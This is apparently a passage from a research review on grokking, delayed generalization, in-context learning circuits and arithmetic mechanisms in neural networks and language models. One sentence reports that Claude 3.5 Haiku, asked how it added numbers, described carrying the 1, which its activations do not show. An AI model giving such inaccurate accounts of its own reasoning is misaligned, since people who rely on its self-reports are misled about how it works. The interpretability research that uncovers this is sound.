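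Song and Ye's result is another reason for caution about Kataria's claim that data matters much more than capacity. In their wider transformers, doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters, which on their fit would cut the time to generalize by a factor of almost five. Song and Ye used a different type of network from Kataria, covered a far wider range of sizes, and kept the learning rate and weight decay fixed in their main experiment. Any of these differences could explain the gap between the two results. The claim may hold for the networks Kataria tested, but it isn't a general law even for modular arithmetic.

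A wider network can train in fewer steps and still use more computation. In Kataria's networks, the computation per step grows roughly with the square of the width, so doubling the width saves about a sixth of the steps but uses about 3.3 times as much computation over the whole run.

### Generalizing without weight decay

The efficiency theory relies on weight decay, yet some networks grok without it. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suspect that gradient descent, the method that adjusts the parameters, has a similar effect on its own, and that weight decay strengthens it.

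Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer a different explanation. Early in training, the parameters may move so little that the network behaves almost like a linear model:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here f is the network's output for input x, w₀ is the starting parameters, w is the current parameters, and ∇f is the rate at which the output changes with each parameter. In this near-linear phase, the network fits its training data using the features (patterns in its activations) it had at the start. It generalizes later, once the parameters have moved far enough to create features that suit the task.

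Kumar and colleagues tested this by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A large constant lets the network fit its data with smaller changes to its parameters, which keeps it near-linear for longer. Raising the constant lengthened the delay and lowering it removed the delay, including in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. They also trained a network on addition modulo 23 without weight decay, and it generalized late while its parameters grew. Grokking therefore does not always require parameters to shrink. However, the network trained on 90% of the addition table, so this result provides little evidence about what happens when data is scarce.

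*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) accepts that grokking can occur without weight decay when a network chooses among fixed answers, but states that, as far as its authors know, grokking requires weight decay when the network predicts a quantity. Kumar and colleagues had already reported a counterexample, a network that learned to predict the value of a polynomial and generalized late without weight decay.

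When data is scarcer, a rounding error may be why weight decay seems necessary. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that once a network has memorized its training set, most of each update only makes its existing scores larger, which reduces the loss without changing any answers. Eventually the right answer's score is so far ahead that the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when the lead over all the other answers combined reaches about 16.6, because e^−16.6 is about 0.00000006, too small to register when added to 1. The training signal for the right answer then becomes zero, and learning can stop permanently.

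With less data, the networks reached this point earlier, sometimes before they made any progress on unseen pairs. Prieto and colleagues replaced the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities with one that avoids such extreme values. Networks trained on 40% of the table for addition modulo 113 had stayed at chance on unseen pairs. With the new formula, they generalized without weight decay, even though their parameters grew. When the researchers removed the part of each update that only enlarged the scores, the delay before generalization disappeared.

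Their replacement formula changes the loss, so it might have helped for reasons unrelated to rounding. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, kept the usual formula and corrected only the rounding. They trained networks without weight decay to compute a² + b² modulo 97. With standard arithmetic, test accuracy reached 61% and then dropped to 23% when the rounding error set in. With the correction, it kept rising to 85%. This is strong evidence that the rounding error itself lowers test accuracy. In networks trained with weight decay, the correction also raised average accuracy on addition modulo 31 from 94% to 100%.

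### What sets the length of the delay?

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, treat the delay as the time weight decay takes to shrink the parameters from the norm of the memorizing solution to that of the general one. Weight decay removes a fixed fraction of the norm at each step, so the time grows with the logarithm of the ratio:

delay ≈ constant × (1/γ) × log(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_gen‖²)

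The shrinkage rate γ is the learning rate times weight decay for the simplest training method, and at least that for AdamW, which most of these experiments used. With a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, γ is at least 0.001. The squared norms in the experiments differed by factors of 7.5 to 28.5, which gives delays of roughly 2,000 to 3,400 steps if γ is 0.001 and the law's constant is 1. Across 293 runs, the delay scaled inversely with both weight decay and the learning rate, as the law predicts.

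Truong and colleagues also argue that a delay can occur only if the memorizing solution has the larger norm. Their proof covers only training with weight decay, so the networks with growing norms that Kumar and Prieto studied don't contradict it. But those networks do show that the law can't be a complete theory of grokking.

Kataria's results are harder to reconcile with this law. The number of examples affects the law through the norms and any change in γ. If γ stayed the same, a fourfold increase in the delay would require the logarithm of the ratio of the norms to quadruple, as it would if the ratio rose from 10 to 10,000. The comparison isn't exact, because Kataria measured the total time to generalize rather than the delay after memorization. But it suggests that something besides the difference in norms makes generalization slow when data is scarce.

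*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a theory from physics to give an almost opposite explanation of what holds a network back. It builds on earlier estimates that far more parameter settings generalize than only memorize. On this account, a network that memorizes quickly gets stuck, much as a liquid that cools too fast becomes glass. Its training signal is then so weak that it moves only slowly towards the more numerous general solutions.

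In Chan and colleagues' transformers, the distance the parameters moved in 20 passes through the data fell about a hundredfold during memorization, and about another hundredfold by the end of training. Whenever movement became too constrained, the researchers swapped around 1% of the parameters within each layer, chosen at random. This substantially shortened the delay before the network generalized, and large random noise had a similar effect. These results support the idea that memorizing networks are stuck, but they don't establish that general solutions win because they are more numerous, since a disturbance could also help a network escape for other reasons.

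The theories make different predictions about size, training time and weight decay:

| Theory | Effect of size | Effect of longer training | Is weight decay necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency | No direct prediction in the original theory | Favours the general circuit above the critical data size and memorization below it | Yes, or a similar pressure |
| Near-linear training, then feature learning | Greater width prolongs the near-linear phase under common settings | Allows useful features to form if there is enough data | No |
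| Numerical instability | No direct prediction | Stops helping once the training signal rounds to zero | No, if the rounding error is avoided |
| Separation of norms | Only through the norms of the two solutions | Ends the delay after a predictable time | Yes |
| Slow relaxation | No direct prediction | Moves the network slowly towards general solutions | No, since random disturbance also speeds it up |

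Several of these explanations could be true at once. A network might start out nearly linear, memorize the training data, and then depend on weight decay both to avoid the rounding error and to favour the more efficient circuit. Leon (2026) reviews this research in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* and concludes that no unified explanation exists and that the accounts may describe different aspects of one process.

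### The separate effects of data, size and training time

Ungrokking gives the clearest causal evidence that data matters, because the researchers changed only the set of examples. Each step used the whole training set, so a larger set didn't mean more steps, and training time didn't confound the result.

Longer training gives a network time to move towards whichever solution the other conditions favour. Above the critical data size, that is usually the general circuit. Below it, further training can replace a general method with stored answers. After numerical collapse, further training may change nothing. Grokking therefore does not show that every memorizing network will generalize if it trains for long enough.

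Of the three factors, size has the least settled effect. Greater width usually helped when data was plentiful and sometimes hurt when it was scarce. The effect of depth is even harder to isolate. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, four of five two-layer networks generalized within 400,000 steps, but none of five four-layer networks did. All five four-layer networks generalized with twice the width, a higher learning rate and weaker weight decay, so the earlier failures don't show that depth alone prevents generalization.

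In these experiments, "more data" also means only a larger share of one finite table. A larger collection of text also brings new patterns, and isolated facts that a network can only memorize. Kataria's exponent of −2.04 therefore can't predict how quickly a language model would replace its heuristics with twice as much text.

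## Does longer training give language models more general methods, and do they last?

Language models get most of their abilities from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in huge amounts of text. Unlike the small networks in grokking experiments, a language model sees most of its training examples only about once. It also learns thousands of tasks together and gets good at them at different times, so if it replaced its heuristics for one task with a general algorithm, its average loss over all text might hardly change.

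### Running out of room to memorize

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a transformer can store by training it on random tokens. Random sequences have no patterns, so a network can predict them only by memorizing them. Each sequence had 64 tokens, and each token was drawn from 2,048 possibilities and so held 11 bits, which makes 704 bits per sequence. As the researchers added sequences, the total stored grew and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with 6.86 million parameters, for example, stored about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 sequences.

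Morris and colleagues then trained networks on ordinary text, which has patterns. To separate memorization from knowledge of those patterns, they counted as memorized only what a network knew about a passage beyond what a better-trained reference model could predict. Error on new text began to fall only when the training set held more information than the network could store, at roughly 100,000 passages of 64 tokens. Beyond that point, networks memorized less about individual passages. One possible reason they mention is that a full network has to share information between passages to save space, which leads it to general patterns.

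They describe this point as the start of grokking. However, they located it by comparing networks trained on different amounts of text, so it is an effect of data and provides little evidence about longer training. Networks also don't always need to fill their memory before they generalize. Song and Ye applied a similar measure to transformers trained on modular arithmetic and found a capacity of only about 0.785 bits per parameter, yet some of those networks generalized without filling it.

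Large language models train on far more text than they can memorize. Morris and colleagues give the example of a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters that trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, or one two-thousandth of the raw text. Compressing the text would narrow that gap but not come close to closing it. The model must therefore rely on patterns, but this doesn't show that it has learned general algorithms, because a set of heuristics also takes less space than a copy of the text.

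### "Local grokking" in OLMoE

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalization in ten released checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They took 10,000 training passages and 10,000 test questions from each of four domains: maths, code, commonsense and chemistry. They counted a passage as memorized once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions and then gave it the test questions.

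Li and colleagues found that the model did not grok all at once. Different passages reached a low loss at different times, and test accuracy began to rise steadily only after many of them had. The researchers therefore grouped passages by when their loss settled, grouped questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, and paired groups with similar content. In the pairs they show, accuracy on the questions jumped some time after the loss on the passages had flattened. They call this "local grokking". The delay was longer for passages whose loss took longer to settle.

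This is weaker evidence than grokking in small networks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a passage can settle before the model has trained on it, because the model can often predict new text from what it already knows. The model may therefore not have stored a passage that the study counts as "memorized". The grouping also creates part of the pattern, because when researchers group questions by the step at which the model starts to answer them correctly, accuracy on each group has to jump at that step. The delay between paired groups is the real finding, but it depends on how the researchers matched passages with questions.

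Li and colleagues also looked inside the model, OLMoE. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. A passage's route is the layer-by-layer list of the experts that contribute most to processing it. The researchers compared two routes by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other.

Early in pretraining, most passages took nearly the same route, but the routes diverged as the model fitted individual passages. After the loss on a group of passages had flattened, their routes became more alike again, especially in the early layers, but more varied in the last layer. The experts that a passage used in neighbouring layers also became more similar. Across the four domains, the correlation between test accuracy and the distance between routes ranged from −0.93 to −0.98, while training loss predicted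 accuracy much less well. But with at most ten checkpoints, any two quantities that change steadily will correlate strongly.

Converging routes show that the model processes different passages in more similar ways. A general algorithm may have replaced many narrow rules, or the same heuristics may now apply to more passages. Li and colleagues didn't switch off experts or patch activations to find out what the shared routes compute, so their study doesn't identify a new algorithm.

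### A circuit that forms in a fixed order

More direct evidence comes from work on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the parameters. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied prompts that label sentences with arbitrary words. Sentences about animals might be labeled "foo" and sentences about food "bar", and the model has to label a new sentence. It can't have memorized the answer, because the labels mean nothing outside the prompt.

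Using activation patching and ablation on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, Gao and Gao found a method that works roughly as follows:

1. Attention heads, the units that move information between positions, store the class of each sentence (such as "animal") at the label that follows it.
2. A signal from the early layers registers whether any label has appeared twice. Without it, the model often gives no label at all.
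3. At the end of the prompt, heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with the stored classes and copy the matching label.

The same parts worked for topic, language, sentiment and telling questions from statements. No matter how many examples the prompt contained, they failed for classes that the models didn't already represent in a readable form, such as words with a certain third letter. The method is a general way to look up labels, but it doesn't let the models learn an unfamiliar rule.

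To see when these abilities appear, Gao and Gao tested checkpoints of two OLMo-2 language models, one with about 1 billion parameters and one with 7 billion:

| Ability | 1B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a label that has appeared twice | From the first checkpoint, at 21 billion tokens | From the first checkpoint, at 42 billion tokens |
| Withholding a label when none has appeared twice | Appears between 315 and 839 billion tokens | Already present at 42 billion tokens |
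| Matching a new sentence to the label for its class | Never appears, even at 4 trillion tokens | Appears by 630 billion tokens |

Training longer, and so on more text, gave the 7B model a more general way to choose a label. But the 1B model never developed the heads that match classes, even after training on more than six times as much text as the 7B model had seen when the ability appeared. Size alone can't explain this, because Gao and Gao found such heads in Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller model from another family. The two families may differ in their training text or design.

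The checkpoint evidence is weaker than the evidence for the circuit itself, because Gao and Gao tracked the circuit's parts during training mainly through the models' answers to 30 prompts of each kind. At 630 billion tokens, the 7B model correctly answered about 20 of the 30 prompts in which every label appeared once (67%). Choosing at random between the right label and its rival would give about 15. The 7B model continued to copy after the later abilities appeared, so it added a more general method without discarding the simpler one.

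### Chaining facts and comparing them

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) asked whether very long training can teach a network to combine facts within a forward pass. They trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. In the chaining task, it had to combine facts of the form "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" to give the birth year of Barack's wife.

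The dataset had 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 single facts. The network trained on all of these facts and on chains built from 95% of them. The researchers then tested it on new chains built from the same 95% and, separately, on chains built from the remaining 5%, which it had seen only as single facts.

After about 14,000 steps, the model answered over 99% of its training examples correctly, but its accuracy on new chains of the familiar kind had never exceeded 9.2%. After about 50 times as many steps, that accuracy was almost perfect. On chains of facts that it had seen only on their own, the model showed no sign of success even after 2 million steps.

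Patching showed why. After grokking, the lower layers look up the first fact and find Michelle, and the upper layers look up Michelle's birth year. The upper layers can't use facts stored in the lower ones, so the network needs a second copy of every fact it uses in the second step. Training favors making that copy only for facts that come second in some training chain, so the network can't use the other facts in the second step. It has learned a real two-step procedure, but not a general algorithm for chaining the facts it knows.

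In the comparison task, the network had to determine, for example, which of two people was younger. It again generalized only after long training, but this time it also succeeded with facts that it had seen only on their own, never in a comparison. The network looked up both ages at the same time in the same lower layers, and the upper layers compared them. It therefore needed only one stored copy of each fact, and could retrieve facts it had never seen compared as easily as any others.

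In a harder version, Wang and colleagues withheld some entities' values and gave the network only comparisons between those entities and others. The network reached 99.3% accuracy on new comparisons between two entities with withheld values, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It had inferred most of the missing values from the comparisons.

How quickly the network generalized on the chaining task depended on the ratio of chained facts to single facts in the training data. At a ratio of 18, it reached 96.7% on new chains before it had finished fitting its training data. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio did not change the relative delay. Wang and colleagues say that this seems to contradict the idea of a critical data size, and suggest that the mix of training data matters instead. They explain the result by circuit efficiency, or how much each circuit has to store. With 7.2 chained facts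 per single fact, a memorizing circuit has to store 8.2 items for each single fact, while the two-step circuit needs at most two. Raising the ratio therefore increases the storage needed for memorization relative to the two-step circuit. Adding entities increases storage for both circuits in proportion, so neither gains an advantage. These findings may not conflict with those on modular addition, because extra pairs there increase the storage needed for memorization alone.

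The transformer fails at chaining partly because each layer has its own parameters. When Wang and colleagues shared parameters between layers, so that the second lookup could use the same stored facts as the first, accuracy on the hard test improved.

Ordinary text probably contains far fewer chained facts per single fact than the training data in these experiments. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci's *Grokking in the wild* (2025), cited in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), uses data augmentation (adding generated examples) to extend the approach to real-world questions that need several facts. Because this changes the training data, it doesn't show that ordinary pretraining would produce the same circuits.

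### General methods that fade

Longer training can also move a network away from a general method. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of handwritten characters in which every character but the last was followed by its label. The network had to supply the missing label. Each sequence included three labelled characters of the same class as the last one, so the network could copy their label. It could also memorize the labels, because each of the 1,600 classes kept the same label throughout training.

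To measure in-context learning, the researchers relabelled the characters 0 or 1 at random in each test sequence, which made memorized labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose, then fell as training continued for up to 50 million steps. Training loss kept falling throughout, so it did not reveal the decline. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before accuracy reached its peak.

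Singh and colleagues call this the opposite of grokking, because the network replaces a method that works for new labels with one that works only for old ones. Making the network deeper had no consistent effect on the decline, but making it wider or using more classes slowed it. Penalizing large parameters seemed to prevent the decline over the training lengths they tried, which suggests that the in-context circuit needs a smaller parameter norm than the stored labels do.

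In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied why in-context learning appears and then fades, using a two-layer network and prompts that each contained two labelled characters. They swapped the two labels to test whether the network's answer came from the prompt or from what it had learned in training. Early in training, the network gave the label that the prompt paired with the last character. Later, it gave the label it had learned for that character, even though the prompt paired that label with a different character.

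In the later method, the network used the labels in the prompt as a list of possible answers and its stored knowledge to choose between them. When the right label was missing from the prompt, the network did barely better than chance. When the right label was present but next to the wrong character, the network chose it over the other label in the prompt 98.7% of the time.

In both methods, heads in the second layer copy a label to the output. The first layer changed from linking each label to the character before it to processing each label on its own. When the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, the network's behaviour hardly changed. So the narrower method replaced the general one partly by reusing its components.

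This account also suggests how to make in-context learning last. The labelled drawing in the prompt normally differed from the one the network had to label, so the network matched them imperfectly, while a memorized label is always the same. When the researchers used the same drawing in both places, in-context learning persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one. The general method had faded because the alternative fitted the training data slightly better.

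### Fit against complexity

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied a problem with exact formulas for both the narrow and the general method. Each prompt contains up to 16 examples of a hidden rule, y = w · x + noise, where x is a list of eight numbers and w is a list of eight weights. The network must predict y for the next x. Each w is one task, and the network trains on a fixed set of M tasks, with new examples every time.

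If only the training tasks matter, the best method is to average their weights according to how well each one fits the prompt:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here ŵ is the estimate, Eᵢ is the total squared error of task i on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. If any task could occur, the best method is ridge regression, which estimates the weights from the examples without using the list of training tasks:

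ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X and y contain the examples so far, and I is the identity matrix. In one dimension, suppose every training task is a line with a slope of 1 or 3, and the points in a new prompt lie on a line with a slope of 2.6. With enough examples, the first method gives a slope of 3, while ridge regression gives a slope close to 2.6.

With up to about 64 training tasks, an 8-layer transformer behaved like the narrow method and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The researchers then gave it more examples of each task without adding tasks. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra examples moved it towards the narrow method, while above the threshold they moved it towards ridge regression, even though the narrow method would have given a lower training loss. The threshold was the same whether the extra examples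 came from more training steps or from more examples per step, which suggests that the variety of tasks mattered more than the number of steps.

The threshold, meaning the number of different training tasks needed to keep the general method, fell with stronger weight decay and rose with more layers or greater width. For a 4-layer network, it was only about 2,900 tasks.

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) followed two-layer networks with 2.65 million parameters through training on the same problem. When the number of training tasks was intermediate, error on new tasks fell and then rose. The networks approached ridge regression before they specialized in the training tasks.

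Carroll and colleagues explain this with a theory of how Bayesian inference chooses between solutions. In its simplest form, the theory gives each solution a score, and the lowest score wins:

score = n × loss + λ × log n

Here n is the number of training examples and λ measures the solution's complexity. In a made-up example, ridge regression has a loss of 0.30 and a complexity of 10, while the narrow method has a loss of 0.29 and a complexity of 100. With natural logarithms, ridge regression has the lower score until n reaches about 104,000, after which the narrow method does. A simple solution can therefore be favored at first and replaced later, because the more complex solution's advantage in fit grows faster with n than its complexity penalty. Carroll and colleagues estimated the complexity of their networks during training and report that the estimates support this explanation. *In-Context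 Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also explains the choice between general and memorizing solutions as a trade-off between fit and complexity.

The same trade-off makes sense of grokking. In modular addition, stored answers and rotation both fit the training pairs, so the stored answers add complexity without improving the fit, and the general method can last. In the regression problem, the narrow method always fits a finite set of training tasks better, so the formula, taken literally, implies that it eventually replaces the general one, however many tasks there are. Raventós and colleagues didn't see this above their threshold. Their networks may have lacked the capacity to store that many tasks, which would fit the higher threshold in larger networks, or may not have been trained for long enough.

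It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that natural language delays the loss of in-context learning because it has many classes, most of them rare. On thirty prompts in which every label appeared once, OLMo-2 7B gave the correct label about 2.4 times the probability of the competing label after 630 billion training tokens, and about 2.1 times after 3.9 trillion. With so few prompts, that difference is too small to count as a decline.

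## Do larger language models solve the same task by a different method?

If making language models larger moves them towards general algorithms, a large model should do some task by a method that a small model lacks. Arithmetic is a good test because researchers know what an exact method would look like, and several groups have studied the internals of the same models.

### A bag of heuristics for arithmetic

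In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, Pythia-6.9B, and GPT-J with 6 billion. They used activation patching to find the parts that matter for arithmetic, for example by inserting activations from "21 + 17 =" into Llama 3 8B's run on "226 − 68 =". They tested attention heads and also MLP layers, which process each position separately. A few heads copied the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produced the answer. When they set everything outside this circuit to its average activation, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured as the right answer's score relative to the highest score.

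Only about 200 neurons in each of these MLP layers (roughly 1.5%) were necessary for this. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the prompt and raises the scores of certain answers. Roughly, the neurons' votes for an answer r add up to

score(r) = Σ aₙ × vₙ(r)

where aₙ is how strongly neuron n responds to the prompt, and vₙ(r) is how much it raises r for each unit of response. Some neurons respond when a number or the result falls within a range, others when it has a certain remainder (such as being even), and others when the two numbers are equal. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often raise no particular answer and instead pass a feature on to later layers.

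The answer to 226 − 68 is 158. One neuron that Nikankin and colleagues found raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180. If a second neuron raised the scores of answers between 140 and 160, a third raised those of answers ending in 8, and each added one point, then 158 would get three points, while 148, 157 and 168 would get two each. The model would choose the right answer even though no single neuron identifies it.

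An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such heuristic. The researchers then switched off the neurons for one type of heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on prompts that the heuristic covers, and by less on other prompts. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other heuristics still contributed to the right answer. In a more demanding test, the researchers used only the numbers in a prompt to predict which neurons the model's answer would depend on. Switching off those neurons reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated heuristics.

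The model's errors also fit this account. On average, prompts that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons than prompts it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

Nikankin and colleagues report similar results for all four models, so a nearly ninefold increase in size, from Llama 3 8B to 70B, didn't remove the heuristics. Longer training didn't remove them from Pythia-6.9B either. At step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics applied to the problem already brought accuracy close to zero, and it still did at step 143,000. At each checkpoint, the neurons that kept their heuristic until the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. A sixfold increase in training therefore refined the set of heuristics without replacing it. The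 analysis can't show what the model did before step 23,000.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant* (2026) extended the range of sizes downwards by applying the same classification to Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. It compared arithmetic problems written in symbols, words and code. In all three models, neurons mostly kept the same heuristics across the three forms, although agreement was lower for division. So these heuristics each cover a limited set of numbers but are not tied to one way of writing a problem. Because the method sorts neurons into heuristics, it would not reveal a general algorithm operating alongside them.

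### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in the same kind of computation. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In each model, the activations for a number a roughly follow the formula

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a matrix that converts these nine values into activations. As a increases, its representation moves along a line while going round circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, much like a point on a coiled spring.

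To test whether the models use this structure, the researchers patched the fitted helix into a run on a different sum. In GPT-J, patching in the real activations raised the right answer's score by up to 8.34. The helix alone raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical compression to nine values and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. The helix did better than the standard compression when the model subtracted 23 from a number, but worse when it multiplied by 1.5 or did integer division by 5, so the models may use other structure for those two tasks.

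Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add with the clock method, which small networks use for modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices for a and b to the end of the prompt, MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn that into an answer. Each circle contributes something different. If the model scored answers as the small networks do, by adding up cosines, the scores for 47 + 38 would be:

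| Answer | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 84 or 86 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 75 or 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 185 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The three short circles separate 85 from its neighbours, and the long one separates it from 75 and 95. Only the straight-line part of the helix can separate 85 from 185.

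Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into one for a + b. When they replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with values from their fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real values. The helix for a + b also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models (98.0%, against 80.5% for GPT-J). They suggest that Llama's different type of MLP layer may be the reason, and acknowledge that the clock could be one of several methods working together.

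### Do these accounts contradict each other?

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024, seems at first to use another method. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) summarizes earlier work as showing that one pathway estimates the size of the answer and another finds its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first pathway gives a sum near 92. The second gives a last digit of 5, because the numbers end in 6 and 9, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, which is not what its activations show.

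This is close to a bag of heuristics with two kinds of rule. But a narrow rule can serve many tasks. The model also uses its rule for "6 plus 9" outside explicit sums, for example when it predicts the year in a journal citation from the volume number. When researchers replaced that rule with the one for "9 plus 9" in the citation task, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and much of their apparent disagreement comes from describing the same neurons differently. Nikankin and colleagues classify a neuron that responds when a sum ends in 5 as a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe its response as a wave that repeats every ten numbers. The same difficulty arises with small networks that learn modular addition.

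The accounts differ on how much of the computation one formula explains. Nikankin and colleagues consider wave-like features only part of a larger mechanism with many other kinds of heuristic. This is compatible with the fitted waves failing to recover a quarter of performance. But Kantamneni and Tegmark have good causal evidence for an intermediate representation of a + b, which a collection of unrelated heuristics voting on the answer would not need.

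Two other studies report more structure than the bag-of-heuristics account suggests. *Modular Arithmetic* finds separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in a range of models, including ones that tokenize numbers differently. For 347 + 231, these groups compute 7 + 1, 4 + 3 and 3 + 2, and the study concludes that such models do more than apply heuristics. However, this example involves no carrying, so three separate lookups would solve it. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) followed multi-digit addition through the layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct. It describes a process that is more complex than pattern matching or recall but not directly equivalent to the method people learn.

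Kantamneni and Tegmark used only numbers that the models read as single tokens, as did Nikankin and colleagues, so neither study shows whether the method extends to numbers of any length. Testing longer numbers would be a better way to find out than describing the method in more detail. Nikankin and colleagues add that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

### Comparing lengths and weights

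Sasaki and colleagues tested newer models, Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion, on comparing quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, 110 exceeds 1.2 by 1.96, but a metre exceeds a centimetre by 2.00, so 1.2 m is larger by only 0.04. A model that uses only which numeral is larger and which unit is larger has one cue favouring each quantity.

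Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and fell sharply when they were close. This pattern can't distinguish heuristics from an exact method, since a noisy exact method would also fail on close comparisons. The researchers therefore tried to control the models' answers. They identified the parts of the activations that best matched the differences between the numerals and between the units. They then inserted the numeral difference from one prompt and the unit difference from another, and checked whether the model chose the quantity this combination implied.

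In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this worked better at every reported layer than the same test with both quantities converted to a common scale. The converted quantities also had an effect, but a weaker one. The other models showed the same pattern. Within the Qwen3 family, a model 3.5 times larger did not switch to converting the units first. The 32-billion-parameter model extends the size range, but it belongs to a different family, so size isn't the only difference.

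### The same procedure in small and large Pythia models

The Pythia models allow a cleaner comparison because they share the same design, training text and number of training steps. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. It used four simple tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

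They examined one task in most detail. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". The circuit works in three steps:

1. Some attention heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Other heads pass this on to the end of the prompt and turn attention away from "John".
3. Further heads copy the remaining name, while others lower the score of the repeated one.

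Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the models' performance depended on each step. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the heads in step 3 accounted for more than 70%, and the scores for the other steps were generally above 50%. Once the circuit had formed, the measures stayed stable for the rest of training.

The individual heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, and other heads took over. So a change in components doesn't imply a change of method. The models also differed slightly by size. For example, the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head that the larger models used to detect repeated names.

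Larger models didn't reliably develop the method earlier in training. The attention heads that copy names appeared after between 2 and 8 billion tokens of training in models of different sizes. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the task fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model.

These results show that a seventeenfold increase in size can leave a procedure largely unchanged. They are weaker evidence about harder tasks, because Tigges and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that small models could learn and on which larger models did hardly any better. A larger model gains little by changing a method that already works. The researchers expect that more complex tasks might show different trends. One such case is matching sentences to labels, which only the larger OLMo-2 model learned.

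### More connections, but a smaller share

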